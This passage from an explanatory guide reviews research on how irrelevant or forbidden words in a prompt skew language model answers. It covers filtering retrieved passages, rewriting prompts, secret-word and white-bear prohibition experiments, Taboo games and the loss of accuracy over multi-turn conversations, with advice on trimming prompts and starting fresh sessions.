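| Original | Henry likes koalas and can't eat nuts. Plan his birthday dinner. | None | Koalas, eucalyptus, perhaps Australia |
| Trimmed | Henry can't eat nuts. Plan his birthday dinner. | Henry's interest in koalas | Nothing about koalas |
| Substitute | Henry likes animals and can't eat nuts. Plan his birthday dinner. | Which animal he likes | Animals in general, perhaps a meatless menu |

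For the menu alone, the trimmed version is best because it leaves out only a fact that doesn't affect what Henry should eat.

The choice is harder if the user also wants a cake decorated with a koala. The trimmed prompt can't produce one, and the substitute may produce a cake with a giraffe on it. It is better to split the request, using the trimmed prompt to plan the menu and a separate prompt that mentions koalas to design the cake.

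### Filtering retrieved text

Deleting words by hand is impractical when software assembles the prompt. Many assistants search for documents and insert the results before the user's question, and some of those passages are irrelevant. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama-2-13B was asked who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly on its own, but wrongly when a retrieved passage was added about an actor named Jason who played a character called Cooper.

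Their filter uses a *natural language inference* model, a program that classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The one they chose has 407 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of the model that writes the answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model answers the question without the passage.
2. It answers again with the passage in the prompt.
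3. The inference model estimates the probability that the second answer, read together with the question, follows from the passage.
4. If the probability is at least 50%, the software keeps the second answer. Otherwise it returns the first.

Yoran and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions. Random passages lowered Llama-2-13B's scores by more than 10 points on average, and the filter prevented most of that loss. Without the filter, even the top Google result lowered scores on two sets, which required common-sense reasoning or rough estimates.  With the filter, it didn't.

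However, the filter was too strict, and it lost part of the benefit on the sets where search results helped. Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which it had rejected a passage that led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the answer did follow from the passage and the inference model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer did not follow from the passage alone. Language models can combine a passage with what they learned in training, but the filter is meant to accept a passage only if the answer follows from it alone.

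In principle, the same check would catch the school bus driver, because no job follows from "He likes yellow". But it would be useless for stories and recipes. They don't follow from their prompts the way a fact follows from a passage, so the filter would reject the context every time.

### Rewriting the prompt before answering it

A more flexible filter has a language model rewrite the prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed this at Meta and borrowed the name from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. Their method takes two calls to the model:

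1. The first call contains the user's whole text and an instruction to extract the useful part, with the background and the question under separate labels.
2. The second call contains only the extracted text, and the model answers from that.

They tested the method on Llama-2-70B-chat. One test used 200 trivia prompts in which the user also offers an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". The model answered 62.8% correctly with the opinions included and 82.0% when the researchers removed them by hand. The automatic rewrite raised accuracy to 80.3%, about nine tenths of the gain from removing the opinions by hand. A small part of that improvement came from an instruction in the second call to give an unbiased answer.

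Weston and Sukhbaatar's second test is closer to an association effect than their test with opinions, since an opinion about the answer is not really irrelevant. They ran the method on the arithmetic problems from Shi and colleagues. One problem asks about Mary's candy but includes an added sentence about Max's books. The model included the 1,000 books in its equation and answered 328 pieces of candy. When the rewritten problem left out Max, the model gave the right answer, 25. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3% on problems with an added sentence on the same topic, and by about 12 points on those with a sentence on an unrelated topic.

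In a variation on the trivia test, Weston and Sukhbaatar kept the original text in the second call and put the rewritten version after it. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5% because the opinions were still in the model's context. Someone who edits a prompt by hand therefore gets more of the benefit by replacing the old version than by pasting the clean one underneath it in the same conversation.

### What newer tests add

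All three of these experiments date from 2023 and used models much weaker than current ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of a System 2 Attention rewrite on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Several recent studies suggest that these models do the filtering themselves, but imperfectly.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 sets of tasks, with and without distracting text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 on clean prompts to 70.8 with a random document in the prompt, 62.5 with a random earlier conversation, and 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. (The average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's worst results.) On a test of social stereotypes, the same model scored 94% on clean prompts and 90%, 84% and 60.5% with the same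 three kinds of distracting text, in the same order.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy declined as the models wrote more reasoning about prompts with distractors. They also tried *context engineering*, the deliberate selection and arrangement of what a model reads, and report that it failed to restore the lost accuracy. This is discouraging for automatic filters, but deletion could still work, because the models did much better on the clean prompts, which are what a perfect filter would have produced.

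Two other studies point the same way:

- Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic problems with a controlled amount of distracting material. The distractions affected both the steps that models chose and the arithmetic within those steps.
- *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes how irrelevant text makes models reason more briefly. Further training brought a model's reasoning back to nearly its normal length on a set of mathematics problems, but accuracy was still lower than with a clean prompt.

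The newest results are more reassuring on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by less than one point on each test. The losses may be so much smaller than Lee and colleagues found because the models are newer, because the added text has no meaning, or both. Most of the models in this experiment ran with reasoning switched off, and the rest used the lowest reasoning setting.

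Average accuracy was stable, but accuracy on individual questions changed a lot in both directions. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it. After they corrected for chance differences, GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped by 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of a set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.4's dropped by 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of a broad test of academic knowledge. Other questions became easier by similar amounts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, even gained 8.5 points overall on the science questions. Which questions changed for one model was almost unrelated to which changed for another.

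If removing even nonsense can change an answer, getting a different answer after deleting the koala sentence doesn't prove that the mention of koalas caused the original one. This is another reason to test with a neutral replacement sentence.

### What filtering costs

System 2 Attention needs an extra call to the model, which has to copy everything worth keeping from the prompt. If 900 words of a 1,000-word prompt are relevant, the model writes 900 words before it starts on the answer. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end when copying a long text, such as a poem. They suggest having the model write out only the parts to remove. This is also safer for an ordinary user, because a short list of proposed deletions is easy to check.

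Checking matters because a filter may delete something the task needs. If it removes the mention of nuts from Henry's prompt along with the koalas, the result is much worse than a strange menu. A filter may also remove useful hints. When users in the trivia test suggested the right answer, Llama-2-70B-chat did better with the suggestion than without it, and the rewrite removed that advantage.

The model that rewrites the prompt also reads the troublesome word, which can influence the rewrite. A model that answers "eucalyptus leaves" may well treat the koala sentence as relevant to the man's favourite food and keep it. Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge that their method doesn't always remove the irrelevant text, and on the trivia prompts that suggested a wrong answer, it did slightly worse than deletion by hand. Nobody appears to have measured the Leak-Rate of a rewritten prompt. Comparing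 its results with those from a prompt trimmed by hand is a useful check.

The harm from removing text is hardest to foresee when the text looks irrelevant but helps the model. The sentence about Russian in Niu and colleagues' Argentina example is a good test for any filter. A filter that selects relevant facts would probably delete it, and an inference model would reject it too, since "Spanish" doesn't follow from a statement about Russia. Llama-3.1-8B would then go back to predicting "love" and "football".

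Niu and colleagues found that a distracting sentence both helped and harmed a model's answers about capital cities. A sentence about another country's capital raised the wrong city's logit by 4.2, but it also raised the right city's by 1.2. Its form may have indicated what kind of answer was needed, while its content pushed the model toward the wrong city.

The user can often keep a hint's benefit without the unwanted association by putting the hint into the request itself. For example, the prompt "The official language of Argentina is" makes the question clear without a sentence about Russia. If an answer gets worse after a deletion, the user can work out what the deleted sentence made clear and state that directly, in words that don't bring the unwanted idea back.

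## Telling the model to avoid a word or idea

Deleting the trigger from a prompt can't fix every unwanted association. A profile of a man who likes yellow has to mention yellow, and an association learned in training has no trigger in the prompt to remove. Forbidding the unwanted idea is a natural alternative, with an instruction such as "don't make him a school bus driver". Developers do this too. OpenAI once instructed a model not to talk about goblins.

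Instructions to avoid a word or idea usually keep the forbidden word out of the answer. They are much less reliable at keeping out related ideas, and strongly worded instructions can make the model overcorrect (over-avoidance).

### Why the instruction brings the word back

If someone asks for a birthday menu and adds "Don't mention koalas," that instruction puts "koalas" into the context. Contextual entrainment then makes the word more likely, and related words such as "eucalyptus" may be more likely too.

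The words "don't mention" make a model less likely to use the named word, since instruction-tuned models have learned to follow such requests. But the instruction forbids only that word, while naming it also makes related words more likely. For example, a model told not to mention koalas can leave them out of a menu and still fill it with eucalyptus.

Telling a model not to mention koalas adds a mention of koalas to the prompt, which might otherwise have none. Forbidding an idea before it has caused trouble is therefore unwise.

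Holtzman and West suggest another reason why telling a model to avoid a word can still influence what it writes. To avoid the word, the model needs information about it while writing, and that information can affect its other choices. If a story could equally be about an office worker or a second violinist, a slight push toward "violin" is enough to decide between them. This is a hypothesis, because their experiments examined only the finished texts.

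### The secret-word experiment

Earlier sections used parts of Holtzman and West's experiment, published in May 2026, but its main purpose was to test prohibitions. They gave each model one of 15 words and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The words included objects such as "violin" and "cactus", abstract ideas such as "patience", and neutral words such as "invoice". The instruction that came with the word took one of four forms:

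- **No secrecy:** "Your word is 'X'."
- **Don't reveal:** the model must not mention the word, refer to it or hint at it.
- **Actively hide:** the model must write about something unrelated and avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the word.
- **Decoy:** the model must not mention the word, and should focus on a different word instead.

For comparison, the models also wrote stories with no secret word at all.

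In the main test, the judge (by default the model that wrote the stories) read two stories with different secret words and picked the one that matched a given word. Fifteen words make 105 pairs of stories. Asking about both words in each pair, with the stories in both orders, gives 420 questions per model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The models never used the secret word in their stories, but they often conveyed its meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose secret word was "violin", described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and its bow. Claude Opus 4.6, whose word was "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The table shows how often the judge was right, in percent. Holtzman and West did not report a no-secrecy figure for the last two models.

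| Model | No secrecy | Don't reveal | Actively hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100 | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 41.9 | 8.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 44.6 | 21.0 |

The instruction "Don't reveal" reduced the judge's accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6, but left it far above chance. It made no difference for Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, it removed most of the signal and left the judge's accuracy slightly below chance.

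A second test compared forbidding a word with leaving it out. The judge read two stories, one by a model with a secret word and one by a model without, and had to identify which was which. The judge was right 80% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 70% to 74% for Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. These figures would be close to 50% if forbidding a word worked as well as leaving it out, so leaving it out is clearly the better remedy when possible.

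The experiment probably overstates the problem for ordinary prompts. The secret word was almost the only content in a very short prompt, and Holtzman and West acknowledge that a longer prompt might mask its influence. Many of the 15 words also suggest an obvious scene. With 15 random nouns from a list of fairly common ones, such as "panel" and "banker", accuracy under "don't reveal" fell to between 60% and 70% for the four models that had scored 70% to 79% with the original words.

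In another respect, the experiment may understate the problem. Its main results come from secrets in the system prompt, but chatbot users normally type a prohibition into a message. When Holtzman and West moved the secret and its prohibition to the user's message, accuracy rose for all five models they tested this way. It rose from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 71% to 87% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 42% to 56% for GPT-5.4.

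Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the flagship models of late 2026.

### When the model avoids too much

The stronger instruction lowered the judge's accuracy below 50% for every model, though the difference for DeepSeek V3.2 was small enough to be chance. The judge chose wrongly because the models had steered their stories away from their secrets. For example, when Opus 4.6 was told to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at more than ninety, so a judge looking for patience picks the other story.

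This over-avoidance can reveal as much as the original leak. With GPT-5.4, someone who always chose the story the judge rejected would have been right 91% of the time. When Holtzman and West told the judge to look for topics the writer seemed to be avoiding, its accuracy rose above 50% for Opus 4.6 (60%) and Grok 4 (70%), but not for the other four models they tested this way.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. In another version of the test, the judge read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word. It succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under "don't reveal" and in 2 of 210 under "actively hide". The "actively hide" instruction may therefore be enough for a user who just wants no koalas in a menu. But a user who wants the menu the model would have written if koalas had never been mentioned won't get it, because avoiding Australia can distort a menu as much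 as celebrating it can.

A strong prohibition can also replace one association with another. When told to "actively hide" the secret word, Sonnet 4.6 wrote about lighthouses in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, including those where the word was "violin", "copper" or "entropy". When the word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. The lighthouse seems to be a trained-in association that the model falls back on when told to avoid a subject. Someone who checked these stories only for the secret words would conclude that the instruction had worked, and might not notice the lighthouses until the fifth or sixth story.

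### Giving the model something else to focus on

The decoy instruction paired each secret with a word of a different kind, such as "violin" with "copper". It told the model to focus on the second word and mention neither word.

With Llama 4, the judge's accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, about chance, but the judge matched the decoy to the right story 71% of the time. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.6, accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points, and the decoy leaked too. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose leakage did not shift to the decoy.

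Holtzman and West also had a judge try to name a word from each of 75 decoy stories. It named the real secret in 12 and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same story. This fits their view that a story tends to follow one idea or the other. It could also easily be luck, because if the two kinds of success were independent, only one or two stories would have both on average.

A decoy is therefore most useful when the replacement is welcome. A teacher who is tired of seaside stories about a child named Coral could ask for a story set in a bakery. The bakery will influence the story, as the teacher intended.

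### Why short jokes did not leak

The same secrets had no detectable effect on short jokes. Under "don't reveal", the judge's accuracy was between 46% and 55% for the five main models. These models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was, which left little room for the secret to influence the choice. Opus 4.6 told a joke about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words.

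Length explains only part of the difference. Jokes with a long setup were about as long as the stories, and the judge was right 72% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for DeepSeek V3.2. Five-paragraph essays were only slightly shorter, at about 380 words compared with 450, yet only Llama 4's leaked clearly (71%). For the other models' essays, the judge was right between 45% and 53% of the time. Holtzman and West suggest that the rigid form of an essay leaves less room for the secret to influence the text.

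Even answers of a few words can contain unwanted associations, as with the school bus driver and the eucalyptus leaves. In those prompts the model had to choose among many possible jobs or foods, and only the irrelevant sentence favoured any of them. A strict format probably helps only when it removes the choice that the unwanted word would influence.

### Does a prohibition make things worse?

In one psychology experiment, people first tried not to think of a white bear and were then asked to think about it. They thought about it more than people who had been asked to think about it from the start. Some researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models. Telling a model to avoid an idea could backfire by leaving more of the idea in the output than a prompt that merely mentions it, or more than a prompt that never mentions it.

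*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a rebound of this kind in nine models. The prompts gave a topic, forbade a word and then continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asked for a text about farm animals, forbade "sheep" and went on to discuss cows and pigs. The researchers measured the forbidden word's *surprisal*, which is higher when the word is less likely to come next. The rebound was strongest when the added text was related in meaning, while repetitive text helped suppress the word.

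Mann and colleagues compared the surprisal of "sheep" with its value when long filler text followed the same prohibition. Both contexts contained the word, so the difference shows how its probability changes with the text that follows the prohibition. This comparison cannot show that the prohibition made "sheep" more likely than it would have been without one. A request to *include* sheep might produce the same pattern if recently read words get a larger boost than distant ones.

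In a separate experiment, Mann and colleagues compared the prohibition with a neutral prompt about the same idea. Models that distinguished the two more clearly also had a more persistent rebound, which suggests that a rebound is not simply a failure to register the word "not". But a neutral prompt about sheep also mentions sheep, so the result doesn't show whether leaving sheep out of the prompt would have worked better.

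#### Comparing a prohibition with no prohibition

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Jupiter" for the largest planet in the solar system. Rana measured the probability of that answer with and without an instruction not to use it, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction in place.

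The prohibition failed most often when the model was likely to give the forbidden answer anyway:

| Probability of the word without a prohibition | Answers that used the word despite the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

In 624 of the 2,500 prompts, the model's single most likely answer broke the rule. The prohibition had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures and in 13% of the successes. Overall, it backfired in about one prompt in six with this model. This was most common in failures where the word had been unlikely to begin with, which is another reason not to forbid things as a precaution.

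In 40% of all failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to keep the model from using the word. In another 33%, the prohibition had little effect. Rephrasing the instruction so that it doesn't name the word could help with the remaining 27%, but probably not with these two groups.

Each layer of the model contains attention heads and a *feed-forward network*, which processes the information at one position in the text. Rana also found that in the last layers, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), while the attention heads lowered it slightly. For the words the model was most likely to use, the final layer's feed-forward network raised the logit by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8. Without the prohibition, successes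 and failures looked nearly the same.

To test whether these layers matter, Rana replaced the model's internal state at one late layer with the state from a run without the prohibition. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points where the model had obeyed, but lowered it by up to 15 points where the model had failed to obey. In the failures, then, the prohibition had changed the internal state in a way that made the word more likely.

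Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. This pattern therefore can't be what separates the two, though it is a popular explanation for why models fail. These figures come from the second version of the paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments to correct errors in the first.

Rana's task is harder than most uses of a prohibition because "Jupiter" is the correct answer, so banning it leaves the model with nothing better to say. A model told to keep eucalyptus off a menu still has many good options. However, an unwanted association that appears in nearly every answer resembles the bottom row of the table more than the top.

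#### What remains inside the model

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether a forbidden idea stays active inside a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone, with a request to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal numbers whether a given idea is present.

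At layer 16, in the middle of the network, the average probe score was 0.26 when the prompt left the idea out, 0.83 when it forbade the idea and 0.90 when it asked for it. A forbidden idea was easy to detect, but generally less so than a requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that they did not find the strong version of the white bear effect. However, a few attention heads attended more to the idea when the prompt forbade it.

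A high probe score is not surprising when the prompt contains the word, so the indirect prohibition is a better test. It did not name the bear but forbade any allusion to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The average score across layers was 0.55 for this prompt, 0.14 with no mention of the bear, and 0.77 for a request to include it. The scores ranked in the same order for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

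They therefore also measured how close the outputs were in meaning to each idea. The similarity was 0.273 when the prompt didn't mention the idea and 0.285 when the prompt forbade it. Asking the models to include the idea raised the similarity about ten times as much as forbidding it did. For "self-harm", the models often turned to related subjects such as crisis management and safety planning.

Two details make even the small increase doubtful as evidence that naming an idea brings it back:

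- An unrelated prohibition, such as "Do not mention flowers", left the outputs slightly *closer* to the idea than the direct prohibition did (0.297 against 0.285). Any prohibition might therefore cause a small shift.
- Ramnauth and Scassellati removed outputs that named the idea from the prohibition results, but not from the others. This lowers the score for the direct prohibition and may explain why the unrelated one scored higher.

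The removal also explains why they report that no output named a forbidden idea. Only 375 of the 408 outputs in that group remained. If all 33 removed outputs named the idea, the failure rate was about 8%, close to the 10% for prompts that never mentioned it.

#### Prohibitions in a game of Taboo

Direct prohibitions did much better in the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of five related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play it with 194 Italian cards. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention them, and in 91.2% when the prompt listed and forbade them.

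Reasoning made the instruction more effective. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 72.2% of its descriptions with reasoning off and in 97.4% with it on. With reasoning on, it never used a forbidden word exactly as written, although it occasionally used a word with the same root. Since most flagship models now reason before they answer, they may follow simple word bans at closer to the higher rate.

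However, human players guessed the right word from only 23% of the descriptions written under a prohibition, compared with 38% when software blocked the forbidden words during decoding instead. Candussio and colleagues suggest that prohibitions make a model overcautious, so it leaves out useful information along with the forbidden words. Only eight people took part, making 20 guesses each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

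The Taboo results and the secret-word stories are compatible. In Taboo, the model was already likely to use each forbidden word, so banning the words prevented many violations. In the stories, nothing suggested a violin except the instruction itself.

### Telling the model to ignore whatever is irrelevant

A general instruction avoids naming the unwanted idea. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* tested such an instruction against *expression leakage*, its term for emotional tone that carries over from an irrelevant sentence into the answer. For example, a prompt might include "I lost my keys on the way here" before asking the model to complete "Her passion is".

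The researchers put the instruction "Ignore any irrelevant information in user prompt that is not relevant to the request" before every prompt. They used a classifier to measure whether the answer had moved toward the emotion of the irrelevant sentence. The table gives the leakage rates in percent for the instruction-tuned models, first without the instruction and then with it. As with the Leak-Rate, 50% means no effect.

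| Model | Hand-written prompts | Automatically generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73 → 69 | 80 → 78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67 → 68 | 72 → 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65 → 60 | 66 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 77 → 77 | 82 → 85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73 → 73 | 75 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67 → 71 | 69 → 70 |

The rate fell in four comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in two. The paper's introduction claims that prompting can reduce the leakage, especially in instruction-tuned models, but these figures support its abstract and conclusion, which say that prompting alone is not enough.

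The instruction probably failed partly because the model has to decide what is irrelevant, which is the hardest part of the task. For example, a sentence about lost keys could be the start of a story about the same woman. Telling the model exactly which sentence to ignore would remove this ambiguity, but it would also repeat the unwanted content. All six models are small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

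### Three instructions for the same problem

The yellow example from Gonen and colleagues shows how the alternatives differ. Suppose a user needs a two-sentence profile of a man who likes yellow, including his job. The colour has to stay, but it shouldn't determine the job. The user could add one of these instructions:

| Kind of instruction | Example | What could go wrong | Tested on this example? |
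|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | "Don't make him a school bus driver." | He becomes a taxi driver or a beekeeper | No |
| Positive instruction | "Give him an ordinary office job." | He designs packaging for a lemonade company | No |
| Tighter format | "His job must be accountant, nurse or plumber. Choose one." | Yellow still influences which job the model chooses | No |

The prohibition rules out only one job associated with yellow. A broader version, such as "don't let his favourite colour influence his job", covers them all but resembles the "actively hide" instruction. The model might then avoid anything bright and choose a job associated with dark colours, such as undertaker.

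The positive instruction doesn't mention school buses or anything else yellow, so it adds no new trigger. It also gives the model a basis for choosing some jobs over others, which the original prompt did not. Rana recommends positive wording for similar reasons, and also recommends naming a whole category instead of a single word ("Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris"), but tested neither. The decoy results are the closest evidence that a new focus can shift the model's output away from an old one.

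If the model follows the instruction, the tighter format rules out the school bus driver, but the choice among the three jobs may still be biased. When Chen and colleagues asked models for a person's likely gender, irrelevant scenery shifted the answers even though there were few possible ones. If the man's job doesn't matter, the user can specify one, such as accountant, instead of letting the model choose.

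Naming the job in the prompt is the simplest solution for a single profile. For a hundred profiles, the user could add a job drawn at random from a list to each prompt. This reduces variety, because no job outside the list will appear, but the user controls what is on the list.

To compare the instructions fairly, the user needs three sets of answers: one from the original prompt, one from the prompt with the new instruction, and one from a control prompt with neither the instruction nor the colour. The jobs in the second set should be neither more nor less associated with yellow than those in the third. Counting how often each job appears also helps, because a job unrelated to yellow can replace school bus driver as the most common answer.

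## Starting a fresh session and choosing what to carry over

It is even harder to remove an unwanted idea with an instruction when the idea has already spread through the conversation. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her name a budgeting app for freelancers, and mentions that she and her business partner met while sailing. The first ten suggestions include Harbor, Anchor and Keel. She asks for something less nautical and gets Compass, Beacon and Tidewater. The context now contains her remark about sailing, the nautical names from both lists and the word "nautical", so deleting the remark would remove only a small part of the problem.

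A fresh session removes all the text in the conversation that was causing unwanted associations. It also removes everything useful the user has told the model, so the user has to decide what to carry over.

### Why an association persists

Each new request usually sends the model the whole conversation again, including its own replies. Those replies are subject to contextual entrainment like any other text. Once the model has suggested Harbor, it is more likely to use the word again, and every repetition adds another copy to the context.

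The most direct demonstration comes from *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), which studied speech models that listen and talk at the same time and sometimes get stuck repeating a word. The researchers inserted "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both models they tested repeated the word more often when it had been inserted more times. The experiment only covers repetition of one word, and text chatbots may behave differently.

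Sentence structure and ideas can persist along with words. Pucci and colleagues found that when small models reused the structure of the previous sentence, they also repeated more of its words and meaning. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that early ideas in a list influence later ones. If the first idea for a fitness product is a device that tracks progress, many later ideas may also involve tracking progress. The argument relies on an analogy with human brainstorming, but it describes the naming problem well.

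Two studies suggest that models follow their earlier replies even when they shouldn't. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o rated how closely a model's final answer followed the reply before it. Most final answers followed it closely, and about equally so whether that reply was good or bad. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, imitated their past actions more in identical situations when their context held a longer history.

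*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also offers some evidence against a simple snowball effect. When models talked to each other for many turns, their vocabulary narrowed and consecutive replies shared more wording, but the replies did not become more similar in meaning, and the conversations kept drifting away from their starting topics. Nobody was steering these conversations, though, and a user who keeps asking for names for the same app gives the model much less room to drift.

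Nobody appears to have measured semantic leakage from one turn of a conversation to the next. The best evidence for starting a fresh session comes from research on a different problem, whether models still solve a task when the user reveals the details one message at a time.

### Splitting a task across several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 instructions from standard tests into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the two rates and the target. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

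The other tasks were writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to software, captioning tables and summarizing documents. The researchers ran each instruction ten times on 15 models. Performance averaged 39% lower in the split conversations than with the original instruction. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains very little of the loss.

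GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the best models tested, lost about the same share of their performance as small models did. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem.

The models became much less consistent. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. A bad conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task, and it is often worth starting over.

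Laban and colleagues also tested whether restating the information in the same conversation helped. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
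| One piece per message, then a final message listing them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contains the same information as the single message in the second row, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower when the earlier conversation preceded it. Restating everything recovered only about half the loss. This is a good reason to open a new session instead of pasting a clean request at the bottom of the old one. Weston and Sukhbaatar saw a similar effect when they left the original text above a rewritten prompt.

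These experiments measured performance on analytical tasks and did not measure word associations or include creative writing. Many of the failures had a different cause. A model would guess a missing detail, offer a complete solution too early, and keep relying on it after the user supplied the real detail. One can reasonably infer that earlier turns can influence an answer even after a full restatement, and that a new session removes their influence. The 39% figure does not measure how many nautical names a new session would prevent.

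The loss also depends on the task. When Laban and colleagues split a translation so that each message added two sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once, because they could translate each part separately. A model can also list names one at a time, so it may not fail in this way on a naming task, but entrainment may still affect its output.

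### Results from newer models

All 15 of those models are now old. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, two of them much newer. Splitting the task lowered scores on a 100-point scale by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B.

GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the 2025 experiment, so figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Within the 2026 study, the two newest models lost the least, which suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Training may shrink it further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training small open models on their own answers to complete instructions can largely close the gap. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the flagship models of late 2026.

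Li and colleagues then tested how much of the loss came from the models' own replies. In the finished conversations, they replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the task.

That small average combines large gains and losses. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. It raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required issuing commands to software, but lowered them by 13 points on coding, perhaps because the final answer often builds on earlier code. Some of the changes were probably due to chance. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential single-reply edits three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every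 time, even with randomness set to zero.

The shorter context does not explain the gain. On a subset of the conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply had its original length gave almost the same improvement as using it once.

The models' replies seem to account for little of the loss. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. If they are right, erasing the replies can't help much, because the user's request is still spread across several messages. Rewriting those messages as one complete request addresses both possible causes, the earlier replies and the scattered request.

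Deleting only the latest reply does not reliably help. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which splitting the task had lowered the score, and replaced one reply at a time. On average, 32% of the replacements improved the final answer, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse. The replaced reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on the result.

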